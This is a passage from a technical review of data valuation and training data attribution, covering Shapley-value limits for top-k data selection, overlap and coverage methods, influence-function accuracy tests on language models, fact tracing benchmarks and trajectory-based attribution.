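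One proposal is that anyone who uses data values should publish a DValCard, a short document with six parts. It introduces the valuation, shows where in the development process it took place, and describes the data, the method and the resulting values. The last part covers ethical problems and recommended uses.

Their sample card lists values for 1,600 examples of handwritten digits, with about 10% for each digit. After they removed the 20% of examples with the lowest values, only 0.2% of the remaining examples were 5s, and accuracy fell. The card includes a warning against using the scores to filter this dataset.

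A card lets a data owner see the choices behind a price and dispute them, but it does not show which choices are right, and no one is yet required to publish one. Diehl and Wilson doubt that transparency is enough while the valuer is free to choose the utility function. They suggest that the parties could agree on the function in advance, or that regulators could limit the options for each field.

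## Whether high-scoring examples make a good dataset

Top-k selection assumes that examples with high individual scores also work well together, but they may not. On the sample DValCard, for example, filtering the digits removed nearly all the 5s. Whether high-scoring examples work well together depends largely on how much the examples in the pool overlap.

### Three owners with equal values

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, by Wang and colleagues, proves that in the worst case, Shapley values alone are no more reliable than a coin toss for telling which of two datasets is better. The result covers any test that uses the Shapley values of all n examples to decide whether dataset S₁ is at least as good as dataset S₂ or worse. Such a test has one success rate for cases where S₁ is at least as good and another for cases where it is worse, each measured on the utility function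 that is hardest for the test. A coin toss succeeds half the time in both cases, so its rates add up to 1, and no test based only on Shapley values can have a higher total.

Their example has three data owners and a validation set drawn equally from three sources, A, B and C. In one world, each owner holds data from a different source. In the other, owners 1 and 2 both hold data from A and B, and owner 3 holds data from C. A model answers a validation question correctly if its training data covers the source, so the utilities are:

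| Training data from | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Owner 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Owner 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Owners 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Owners 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Owners 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

In the first world every owner always adds 1/3, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. In the second world, owner 1 adds 2/3 to an empty set. It adds nothing to owner 2 alone and 2/3 to owner 3 alone, for an average of 1/3. It adds nothing to owners 2 and 3 together. The average of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 is 1/3, so owner 1 has a Shapley value of 1/3, and owner 2 has the same by symmetry. Owner 3 always adds 1/3, so its value is also 1/3.

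All three owners therefore have a Shapley value of 1/3 in both worlds. A developer who can afford only two owners' data should be indifferent in the first world, where every pair gives 2/3. In the second world, owners 1 and 3 together give 1, while owners 1 and 2 give 2/3. The developer cannot tell from the Shapley values which world applies.

The information disappears because a utility function for three owners has seven values, one for each non-empty subset, and the Shapley calculation reduces them to three scores. For n examples, it reduces 2ⁿ − 1 values to n scores, so with 20 examples about a million numbers become 20. Many different utility functions must therefore share the same scores. Wang and colleagues showed that, for almost any pair of datasets and any list of scores, some two utility functions produce those scores but rank the pair in opposite orders. The result also covers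 other semivalues, including leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

The theorem describes the worst case over all possible utility functions, including many that no learning algorithm would produce. It also assumes that the developer has only the scores, but a developer who estimates Shapley values by sampling has already measured the utility of thousands of subsets and could use those measurements too. The theorem therefore shows that the success of top-k selection depends on some regularity in the utility function, not that top-k selection fails in practice.

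### When top-k selection is optimal

Wang and colleagues identified one such regularity. A utility function is modular if each example adds a fixed amount whatever else is in the training set. They allow a more general form, which they call monotonically transformed modular:

v(S) = f(w₀ + Σ wᵢ), summed over the examples i in S

Here wᵢ is a fixed weight for example i, and f is any function that never decreases. The utility depends only on the dataset's total weight, but f can level off, so returns may diminish as the dataset grows. For such a utility, they proved that the k examples with the highest Shapley values form the best possible dataset of size k, for every k.

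For some simple classifiers, the utility has this form when it measures whether they label one validation example correctly. In a kernel classifier, each training example votes for its label with a strength that depends on its similarity to the validation example. The weight wᵢ is this strength, positive if the label is correct and negative if it is wrong, and f indicates whether the total is at least zero.

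This form does not hold when particular examples overlap. Suppose a pool holds the two copies of a document, either of which raises accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 with no further gain from the other, and a third document that always adds 0.1. The Shapley values are 0.15 for each copy and 0.1 for the third document, so a developer who keeps the top two keeps both copies and gets an accuracy of 0.8. One copy and the third document would give 0.9, and a random pair gives 0.87 on average. No set of fixed weights can describe this pool. A copy would need a larger weight than the third document because it gives higher accuracy alone, but a smaller one because replacing one of two copies with the third document improves the pair.

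Top-k selection also works when a pool mixes clean and corrupted examples. If replacing any corrupted example with any clean one never hurts performance, whatever else is in the training set, then every clean example gets a Shapley value at least as high as every corrupted one. Wang and colleagues proved that top-k selection is then optimal when k equals the number of clean examples. The theorem does not help a developer choose among the clean examples.

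One experiment used logistic regression to test this, on the original datasets and on versions with some labels flipped. For each subset size k, it compared the k examples with the highest Shapley values against 50,000 random subsets. On the original data, the Shapley selection was about as good as the average random subset, sometimes worse, and well below the best random one. When many labels were wrong, it matched or beat the best random subset. The experiment used the same validation set to compute the values and to judge the selection, which favours the Shapley values.

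Wang and colleagues predict whether Shapley values will work on a given pool by fitting a transformed modular function to the utilities already measured while estimating the values. The leftover error, as a share of the variation in utility, indicates how far the real utility departs from this ideal form. They made 200 versions of each dataset with between 0 and 50% of the labels flipped, and Shapley selections were generally better on the versions with smaller errors. When the error was large, the quality of the selection varied widely, because the ideal form is sufficient but not necessary for success. They are less confident about comparing the error across datasets from different domains.

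They also proved that the error is small when similar datasets have similar utilities. Suppose one draws a random subset, then makes a second subset by switching each example in or out with a probability of one quarter. If the utilities of the two subsets have a correlation of 0.9, some transformed modular function leaves at most 13% of the variation in utility unexplained.

### Duplicates, curvature and coverage

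Other researchers have measured overlap directly. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, assume that the utility is submodular, meaning that an example never adds more to a larger dataset than to a smaller one contained in it. They then use a quantity called curvature:

c = 1 − the smallest ratio, over all examples, of (what the example adds to the rest of the dataset) to (what it adds to an empty set)

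The curvature is 0 when each example adds the same amount whatever other data is present, and 1 when some example, such as a copy, adds nothing once the rest of the data is present. Chi and colleagues proved that the top k examples by any semivalue have at least (1 − c)² times the utility of the best subset of size k, where c is the curvature. This guarantees 81% of the best utility at a curvature of 0.1 and 25% at 0.5. A single redundant document raises the curvature to 1, which removes the guarantee.

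They also measured the shortfall by computing the best order in which to add examples on eight classification datasets. This requires checking every subset, so it is possible only for very small pools. Averaged over all sizes, the best existing method did 8% to 24% worse than the optimal order. No method was consistently the best. Among the baselines, Data Shapley did best on three datasets, Beta Shapley on two, and random selection on one.

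In another test, Chi and colleagues made the examples in each class more alike by averaging their features with those of their neighbours. The average accuracy of Data Shapley's selections fell from 0.738 with the original features to 0.595 with full averaging, and Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf fell by similar amounts. Chi and colleagues used similarity as a stand-in for curvature, which they did not compute.

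Patel, Karimireddy and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?*, constructed a case in which top-k selection does about as badly as possible, even though the utility is submodular and the Shapley values are exact. The task is to choose ten examples from eleven groups, each made of ten interchangeable copies. One copy is enough to get a group's full utility, which is 1 for the first group and 0.99 for each of the others. Each example in the first group has a Shapley value of 0.1, and every other example has 0.099. Top-k selection therefore takes all ten copies from the first group and gets a utility of 1. Taking one example from each of ten groups, including the first, gives 9.91, and ten examples chosen at random cover about seven groups.

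Patel and colleagues showed that drawing examples at random with probabilities proportional to their Shapley values, a natural remedy, can fail just as badly when the pool contains many low-value groups, because most of the draws go to them. Recomputing the Shapley values after each draw does not fix this. Greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the example that most improves the current set, avoids the problem and reaches at least 63% of the best utility if the utility is submodular and adding data never lowers it.

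However, learning is not always submodular. Suppose a model has to learn that numbers from 0 to 1 are small below 0.5 and large above it. It places its boundary halfway between the largest example labelled small and the smallest labelled large. With only the example 0.4, it has seen one label, so it calls everything small and is right half the time. Adding 0.6 places the boundary at 0.5 and makes every answer right. With only 0.6, the model calls everything large and is also right half the time, so neither example is worth much without the other. Patel and colleagues built harder versions of this problem, in which groups become useful only after an unknown number of examples, and proved that no selection method, including greedy selection, can guarantee any fixed share of the best utility.

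Such jumps shrink when a developer adds data to a training set that already covers the main cases. In the number example, if the pool holds m numbers, the largest departure from submodularity above the full pool is at most 4/m on average. Patel and colleagues saw the same decline in experiments with logistic regression and a small image network that tells handwritten 3s from 5s. Patel's abstract for a talk in NCSA's *Machine Learning Seminar* (2026) extends the theory to all uniformly stable learning algorithms, whose results barely change when one example changes. Patel and colleagues advise developers to remove duplicates, make sure the data covers the main cases, and only then select by score. They also suggest scoring clusters or whole sources instead of single examples, because clusters and sources overlap less.

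The cost of ignoring overlap has a simple formula in one idealized case. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, consider a pool with r equally valuable groups of interchangeable examples. Every example then has the same Shapley value, so top-k selection amounts to a random draw. In a large pool it covers about

r × (1 − (1 − 1/r)ᵏ)

groups, while a method that tracks what it has already chosen covers k groups, up to all r. With ten groups and a budget of ten examples, the formula gives 6.5 groups instead of 10. If the scores instead favour a few groups, top-k selection covers even fewer than a random draw.

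Bai and Zhi confirmed the effect on images, using features from a pretrained image model and exact Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour classifier. They chose as many images as there are classes, which is ten for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100:

| Selection method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Classes covered (of 10) | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Classes covered (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.1% | 6.3 | 26.5% | 64.0 |
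| Highest Shapley values | 43.3% | 5.3 | 24.5% | 60.3 |
| Highest Shapley values within each class | 68.2% | 10.0 | 36.3% | 100.0 |
| Greedy coverage | 77.9% | 9.0 | 39.1% | 76.7 |

Greedy coverage ignores the scores and adds images one at a time so that every image in the pool is close to a chosen one. Choosing an equal number of images from each class by the same Shapley values raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 25 points, so the values contained useful information that was lost when they were compared across classes.

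A developer can balance classes only if labels mark the groups that matter, and web text has no such labels. In Bai and Zhi's experiments without labels, greedy coverage beat random selection by 8 to 20 points, while top-k selection by other single-example scores did worse than random. Coverage failed when the model's features did not separate the relevant groups or when example quality varied independently of group. Its advantage is largest when the budget is about as large as the number of groups. On their synthetic data, greedy coverage reached 89.5% accuracy with ten examples, against 63.7% for the best single-example score, but with 50 examples the best single-example score was slightly ahead.

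Despite these failures, one number per example can still specify a good dataset. Patel and colleagues note that one can turn any chosen subset into scores by giving its members a high number and everything else a negative one. Chi and colleagues similarly score each example by its position in the optimal order. But these scores only encode a selection that someone has already made by considering the examples together. They do not measure what each example is worth, and they lose their meaning if the pool changes.

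### One score per validation example

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, keep the Shapley value but stop averaging it over the whole validation set. They argue that two training examples can have the same average value even if they help with different classes of validation examples. Top-k selection by average value therefore does not favor a mixture of the two, and it may select many examples that all help with the same validation examples.

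Predicting whether a model will answer a single validation example correctly is simpler than predicting its accuracy over many. Tian and colleagues assume that, for a given validation example, each training example either never hurts the prediction or never helps it, and they report that real data rarely violates this. Under this assumption, the model usually answers the validation example correctly once the selected data's Shapley values for it add up to more than some threshold. Accuracy over many validation examples does not follow such a rule, because exceeding the threshold on one example cannot make up for falling short on another.

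Nobody knows the threshold for each validation example, so their method, NASH, treats it as random. The result is an objective with diminishing returns for each validation example:

maximize Σ −exp(−λ × total score of the selected data for v), summed over validation examples v

λ controls how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose λ is 1 and there are two validation examples. Training examples A and B each score 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while C scores 0 on the first and 0.9 on the second. Top-k selection of two examples picks A and B, whose scores total 2. The NASH objective is −exp(−2) − exp(0) = −1.14 for A and B and −exp(−1) − exp(−0.9) = −0.77 for A and C, so NASH picks A and C. The procedure adds one example at a time, choosing the one that raises the objective most.

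Scoring training examples separately for each validation example needs no extra training runs, because the accuracy of a model trained on a subset is already an average over the validation examples. Choosing 10,000 of 20,000 training examples with 5,000 validation examples took only about 53 seconds. But the selection step requires a score for every pair of training and validation examples, which is 100 million scores in this case and would be far more for a web corpus.

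Tian and colleagues compared NASH with random selection and Data Shapley on three tabular datasets with logistic regression. NASH beat both at every selection size, even though the data had no added noise, a condition in which Wang and colleagues found little benefit from Data Shapley. NASH also won on two regression datasets and when the utility was validation loss instead of accuracy. With wrong labels added, Data Shapley improved relative to the other methods, as expected, but NASH still beat it.

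The main experiments included two language models. BERT was fine-tuned to judge film reviews and to recognize paraphrases, and Llama-2-7B to decide whether one sentence follows from another. An existing shortcut called FreeShap estimated the Shapley values without retraining these models on many subsets. NASH beat random selection, Data Shapley, TracIn and influence functions on all three tasks. But these are small classification tasks with a right answer for every validation example, so the results are weak evidence about pretraining, where the pool of data is vastly larger and a developer wants the model to do many things.

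### Groups of influential examples

Adding up influence scores has the same problem. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies how to find the k training examples whose joint removal would change a prediction most. The usual approach computes every example's influence once and takes the k highest. The paper proves that this can fail even in linear regression, where people generally consider influence functions accurate.

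One cause is error in the individual scores. In linear regression, the true effect of removing an example is the influence estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, a measure of how unusual its inputs are. In the mean of 1, 2 and 6, every number has a leverage of 1/3. The influence estimate for removing 6 is −1, so the true effect is −1 divided by 2/3, or −1.5. This error can change the order of the examples only when their leverage varies, because an unusual example can then have the largest true effect without having the largest estimate.

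Correcting this error is not enough, because effects do not add up. Hu and colleagues call one such problem amplification. If a dataset has c copies of an example with leverage h, removing all of them changes the prediction by

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times as much as removing one. With four copies and a leverage of 0.2, the factor is 16 instead of 4. A cluster of similar examples with small individual effects can therefore matter more than any of the top-ranked examples. The opposite problem is cancellation, in which removing the two highest-ranked examples changes the prediction less than removing only one of them.

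A partial solution is to remove the most influential example, recompute the scores on the remaining data, and repeat. This adaptive method found groups with more influence than ranking the examples once did on real datasets, including in classification tasks and with neural networks. But it needs a round of scoring for each example removed, which would be impractical for a large language model. Hu and colleagues also question tests that evaluate attribution methods by comparing sums of scores with the effects of removing groups, because these tests assume that the effects are additive.

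Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add the missing interactions to the formula. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ) be the parameter shift associated with example i, f the loss on the target set, H_f the Hessian of that loss, and N the size of the existing training set. Their estimate of how f changes when a group S joins the training data is

−(1/N) Σ ∇f·uᵢ + (1/2N²) ΣΣ uᵢᵀ H_f uⱼ

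The single sum adds up the ordinary influence scores. The double sum runs over all pairs of examples in S, and the term for a pair is positive when the two examples shift the model in similar directions. The second-order version of In-Run Data Shapley and the OPUS score contain a similar term, but only for examples in the same training step.

For example, suppose a document's ordinary influence is a fall in loss of 0.3, and its interaction with itself or an identical copy is 0.2 after dividing by N². Adding one copy changes the loss by −0.3 + ½ × 0.2 = −0.2. Adding two changes it by −0.6 + ½ × 4 × 0.2 = −0.2, so the second copy doesn't reduce the loss any further. Adding up the ordinary influence scores would predict a fall of 0.6 for the two copies.

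For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues showed that the sign of the interaction depends on the labels. Two similar examples are redundant if they have the same label, but if their labels differ, they complement each other because together they show where the boundary between the classes lies.

They removed groups of examples and retrained the models in six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. In all six, their estimates ranked the groups' effects more accurately than ordinary influence functions did. They also used the formula to select data greedily, penalizing each candidate for its interaction with the examples already chosen. With small models, ordinary top-k selection chose examples mostly from a few classes and did worse than random selection, while their method covered about as many classes as a random draw.

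The same method selected instruction data for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. It had the best result on five of seven tasks and consistently beat random selection, while standard influence-based selection did worse than random. This is some of the most direct evidence that ignoring overlap contributes to the poor results of gradient scores in fine-tuning. The method does not reduce the computation needed for scoring, because every candidate still needs a gradient.

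Chi and colleagues improved selection for the same model without valuation scores. They link each instruction's embedding to similar questions from the target tasks, then choose instructions that together cover as many questions as possible. On the DATE-LM fine-tuning benchmark, the 10,000 examples they selected gave an average accuracy of 63.9%, compared with 62.8% for random selection and 62.9% for RDS+. This lead of about one point is roughly three times the variation between their runs. RDS+ led random selection by 1.2 points in the benchmark's own results but by less than 0.1 here, so small differences on this benchmark deserve caution.

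### Why a linear formula can still choose useful data

DsDM chose better pretraining data than random selection did, even though its linear datamodels leave out all interactions between training examples. The results on overlap may explain this in several ways.

Selecting examples requires ranking them correctly, but not predicting utility accurately. Chi and colleagues note that Shapley, Beta Shapley and Banzhaf values are the coefficients of linear formulas fitted to the utilities of subsets, so ranking by them amounts to using a linear datamodel. When they tested predictions of the utility of random subsets, the mean squared error was 2.4 for Data Shapley and 0.019 for their own coverage model. Yet when each method chose 500 examples, the average accuracy over eight datasets was 82.0% with Data Shapley and 82.8% with the coverage model.

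A linear datamodel can also account for some overlap because it is fitted to subsets of the data. If random subsets include each example with probability p, the fitted weight of each of the two copies is 0.3 × (1 − p), because a copy helps only when the other is absent. The weight is 0.15 when p is one half and 0.27 when p is one tenth. With five copies and p at one half, each weight falls below 0.02. Text that the pool repeats many times therefore gets little weight, but selection may then drop every copy. DsDM estimates the weights with TRAK instead, so it may capture this effect only roughly.

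The benefit of choosing high-scoring examples also depends on the quality of the pool. Web text varies far more than a curated benchmark, and training on the sequences that DsDM ranked lowest for SQuAD produced a worse model than training on random data. In such a pool, much of the benefit may come from avoiding harmful text, and Wang and colleagues proved that individual scores work in that case. Top-k selection helps less once filters have removed most of the bad text and the remaining good documents overlap.

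A pretraining set contains millions of documents, and in Bai and Zhi's model, the loss from ignoring overlap shrinks quickly once the budget is much larger than the number of distinct groups. It is unclear whether language modelling meets this condition, since web text may also contain a huge number of distinct things to learn. A large budget also does not help when the scores favour one kind of document. For example, DAiSy's balanced multilingual target set led it to choose mostly Chinese text. The larger gains of Group-MATES, which models relationships between documents, suggest that a purely linear formula misses much of the possible improvement.

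## Whether influence scores predict what retraining would do

Correcting for overlap between examples helps only if the individual influence scores are accurate. Each score predicts how the model would have differed if its training data had been slightly different. Retraining on the changed data would test this directly, but a single document in a large corpus changes the result less than a new random seed does. Researchers have therefore tested the scores by removing large groups of examples, planting examples whose effect they already knew, and fixing every source of randomness in a training run.

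### The linear datamodeling score

The most common test is the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023 along with TRAK. It checks an attribution method against retrained models as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, each with the same share of the examples, often half.
2. Train several models on each subset with different random seeds, and average their outputs on a test example.
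3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the method's scores for the examples in it.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted output and by actual output, and compute the rank correlation between the two lists. It is 1 if the orders match and 0 if they are unrelated.
5. Average the correlation over many test examples.

The test takes a lot of computation. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), which introduced the SOURCE method, uses 100 subsets with five seeds each, for a total of 500 training runs. *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, uses 50 models, each trained on half the data. Few research teams could do this except with small models.

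Random variation between training runs also lowers the score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that the measured correlation is approximately

true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

where R is the number of seeds per subset. λ is the variance that comes from training randomness divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. They estimated λ at 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text. With five seeds, a perfect attribution method would therefore score only about 0.77 on the image classifier and 0.96 on GPT-2. With one seed, it would score 0.48 and 0.85. A low score may say as much about the training noise as about the method, and scores from different models are not directly comparable.

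Vary and colleagues used as few as two seeds per subset to estimate the noise and correct for it. This let them reproduce the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer training runs.

Even with a correction for noise, the test still evaluates only sums of scores. Suppose answering a question requires two facts, and two documents state one fact while two others state the other. By symmetry, all four documents deserve the same score, so every pair has the same predicted output. But four of the six possible pairs contain both facts, and the other two contain only one. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) raises this objection and measures the prediction of group effects separately.

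The test also removes far more data than influence functions are designed for. They extrapolate from a tiny change in one example's weight, while the linear datamodeling score usually tests predictions about removing half the dataset.

### Fragile estimates, or estimates of something else

Wang, Song and colleagues' *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) cites several studies that found influence functions unreliable in deep networks, including Basu, Pope and Feizi's *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021). In its own test on a small network for handwritten digits, influence scores also correlated only very weakly with the results of leave-one-out retraining.

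In 2022, Bae and colleagues argued that influence functions estimate the effect of a local adjustment to the finished model, with a penalty for moving far from it, rather than the leave-one-out value. Grosse and colleagues later adopted this interpretation.

The penalty can matter a lot, as the mean of 1, 2 and 6 shows. Suppose the damping λ is 1, the same as the curvature. The formula then predicts that removing the 6 moves the estimate from 3 to 2.5, while retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. So 2.5 is a poor estimate of retraining, but it is exactly where the estimate settles if one removes the 6's pull and adds a quadratic penalty for moving away from 3.

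After this result, researchers could attribute a weak correlation with retraining either to an inaccurate estimate or to an accurate estimate of a different quantity. Most tests on language models cannot distinguish these explanations, because they compare the scores with examples that the researchers expect to matter.

### Planted examples in fine-tuned models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li and colleagues planted examples in small fine-tuning sets and checked whether influence functions could find them. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with LoRA.

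One test used 20 harmful requests with harmful answers, mixed with up to 230 harmless instructions. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 0.24% of a separate set of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on the mixture with 8% harmful examples, it did so for about 90%. The researchers then took harmful answers from the fine-tuned model and asked each method which training example had influenced them most. The table shows how often the top-ranked example for Llama 2 was a harmful one, in percent:

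| Share of harmful data | Gradient similarity | LiSSA | DataInf | Hidden-state similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| 25% | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| 8% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |

LiSSA, which Koh and Liang used, relies on repeated Hessian products, and DataInf is a faster approximation for LoRA. Picking an example at random would succeed 8% of the time, so all three gradient methods did worse than chance. On Mistral they reached 10% to 21%, against 96% for hidden-state similarity, but its advantage was smaller further down the list. Its top 20 examples for Mistral included 16% of the harmful ones, compared with about 10% for the gradient methods.

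Influence functions also did poorly at matching test sentences to training examples with the same emotion or the same grammatical transformation, though they were almost perfect on arithmetic problems. Li and colleagues fine-tuned new models on the examples selected with each method for these tasks. The examples selected by hidden-state similarity were better training data for emotions and grammar, while all the methods worked about equally well for arithmetic.

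They attribute the failures partly to LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves a Hessian that is close to zero in most directions. Damping then dominates the Hessian, and the damped inverse comes close to a multiple of the identity matrix. This reduces the influence function to gradient similarity, which would explain why the methods with and without a Hessian often gave similar results. They also note that it is unclear when a fine-tuned model has converged, and that the accuracy of the gradient methods was unstable during training.

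"Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?" argues that the most fundamental reason they perform poorly is that they measure changes in parameters, which may not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. This is weak evidence against the formula, because an influence function multiplies the parameter shift by the test gradient, so two shifts of equal length can have opposite scores.

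The test also assumes that the harmful examples are the influential ones. As a group they clearly are, since fine-tuning on harmless data alone left Llama 2 safe. But if 19 harmful examples would do as much damage as 20, each one has a leave-one-out value near zero, like each of the two copies of a document. A perfect estimate of the leave-one-out value could therefore fail this test, which rewards recognizing the kind of example that did the damage, something hidden-state similarity does well.

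### Finding the documents that taught a fact

Tests of fact tracing have produced conflicting results. In the pretraining corpus that Chang and colleagues searched, BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact. In DATE-LM, where the names in the passages no longer matched the query, gradient similarity did much better than BM25. Yu and colleagues note that these benchmarks differ in their data, queries and tasks, so nobody can tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

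Their own benchmark, CATT, changes one property at a time. They fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so the model can learn them only from the supplied documents. In one task, the documents describe made-up functions that always return the same value. In another, the documents contain arbitrary rules, such as sending stalled vehicles to a particular queue. The researchers vary how many documents cover each fact and, for the functions, whether the data also includes distractors, which copy the wording of the test questions but concern an irrelevant function.

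If N documents teach a fact, a method's recall is the share of them that it ranks in its top N. When the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. Adding distractors reduced TRAK's recall to zero. On the routing rules, no gradient method exceeded 0.32.

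BM25 did well in every setting because each invented function has a unique name that appears in both the question and the documents. Hidden-state similarity, the best method in the tests on harmful data, did poorly in all of them. It seems to work when the relevant examples resemble the query as a whole, but not when the connection is a single fact in an otherwise unrelated text.

Yu and colleagues attributed the gradient methods' failures to averaging: the few tokens that state the fact carry almost all the evidence, but a document's score averages them with all its other tokens. The ordinary loss makes this worse by shrinking the gradients of tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and repetition probably raises that probability. For one routing rule, the ordinary loss gave the highest scores within a relevant document to the names of the items being sorted, and the document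 ranked 1,499th of 1,500. With log-odds, the words that give the outcome scored highest, and the document rose to 12th.

Replacing the ordinary loss with log-odds and using only the ten highest-scoring tokens worked much better together than separately. On one dataset with 50 documents per function and distractors, gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01 with the ordinary loss and all tokens. Restricting the tokens alone raised recall to 0.30, switching to log-odds alone raised it to 0.35, and making both changes raised it to 1.00. Across all the datasets, the average gain ranged from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for gradient similarity.

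They also checked the scores by retraining, using an older fact-tracing benchmark, FTRACE-TREx. They removed the documents each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell. When they removed the most documents, TRAK's choices lowered accuracy by 8% with its original score and by 40% with log-odds. For EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30% to 46% with both changes. Restricting the score to the top tokens had much less effect here than in CATT, changing the drop by at most six points in either direction.

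The retraining result is the stronger evidence because it shows that high-scoring documents affect the model and do not merely mention the fact. The size of the gains in CATT probably depends on its use of short invented facts and single-token answers. A developer would also have to choose how many tokens to count without knowing the right answer in advance.

### Removing a property from the corpus

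CATT adds known facts to an already trained model. Sindlinger and colleagues instead removed a property from the training corpus and trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on both the original and the altered corpus. They used between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text.

The researchers studied four grammatical patterns, including reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself" rather than "herself". For each pattern, they used a parser to find every sentence that contained it, then trained one model on the full corpus and another without those sentences. They kept only the test sentences that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, since the filtered data must have made the difference. Then they checked whether influence functions ranked the filtered sentences highest.

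Each test sentence came with an ungrammatical twin, so the researchers ranked the training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than the incorrect one. The table shows the highest share of the top ten results that contained the pattern, for models trained on 5.6 billion tokens of the public-domain text or, in the last row, 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia:

| Pattern or fact | Highest share among influence methods |
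|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "there are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% |
| Facts, with a broad public-domain corpus | 35% |
| Facts, with Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest overall. BM25 found reflexive pronouns perfectly because the decisive word appears in the sentence. It matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on everything else.

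Many of the results that lacked the pattern were still relevant, because a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" also teaches a model to match a pronoun with the noun it refers to. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Dai and others, who removed the most influential of these indirect sentences and retrained. Accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of random sentences, so at least some of the indirect sentences had helped the model.

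The facts came from a benchmark of relations, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. In the top ten results for the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the sentences mentioned both of the things a fact relates, and 66% mentioned just one. But removing a fact from the corpus did not reliably remove it from the model. Of 3,221 facts that Wikipedia mentioned often enough to be learnable, the full model knew only 261 that the filtered model did not. Models may learn many facts from scattered hints that filters miss, so high influence scores for those hints are not necessarily wrong.

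Comparing the correct version with an incorrect one helped influence functions, but an incorrect version is rarely available outside a test. Ranking sentences by their influence on the correct version alone worked about as well for facts and two of the grammatical patterns, but not for reflexive pronouns or words such as "anymore". The models were also small, and the study used a single random seed. Its results suggest that the highest-scoring text is usually relevant, but is often not the text a person would have chosen.

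### When the model saw an example

An influence function is evaluated only at the finished model, so it gives two copies of a document the same score even if one was used at the start of training and the other at the end. This is wrong for pretraining, where the order of the data matters.

Wang and colleagues therefore estimate a different quantity, which they call the trajectory-specific leave-one-out value. It is the change in the final model's loss if an example had been missing from the one training step that used it, with every other step using the same data in the same order. For plain gradient descent, it is approximately

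η ∇L(test)ᵀ (I − ηH₍T−1₎) … (I − ηH₍t+1₎) ∇L(z)

where t is the step that used example z, η is the learning rate, and each H is the Hessian for the batch at a later step. The gradient of z comes from the model at step t and the test gradient from the final model. TracIn leaves out the factors in the middle, which describe what later training does to the example's effect.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, for example, each later step preserves 90% of a document's effect, so 0.5% remains after 50 steps. In a flat direction with a curvature of 0.01, each step preserves 99.9%, and 95% remains after 50 steps. Later documents about the same topic tend to increase the curvature in the directions that matter for that topic. An early document on quantum computing therefore keeps its influence unless many similar ones follow.

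When Wang and colleagues applied their method to a model with 410 million parameters trained on 1% of the Pile, they found that data from a very short period at the start had a large influence on the final model, data from a long middle period had little, and influence then rose gradually towards the end. Selecting data only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 improved the model almost as much as selecting it throughout, which could reduce the computation that online selection needs. However, they validated the scores against retraining only on a small network that classifies digits.

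Their formula also assumes plain gradient descent, as In-Run Data Shapley does. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the error this causes by removing single examples from single steps and continuing the training. They derived a version for AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, and compared how well each formula ranked the true effects:

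| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

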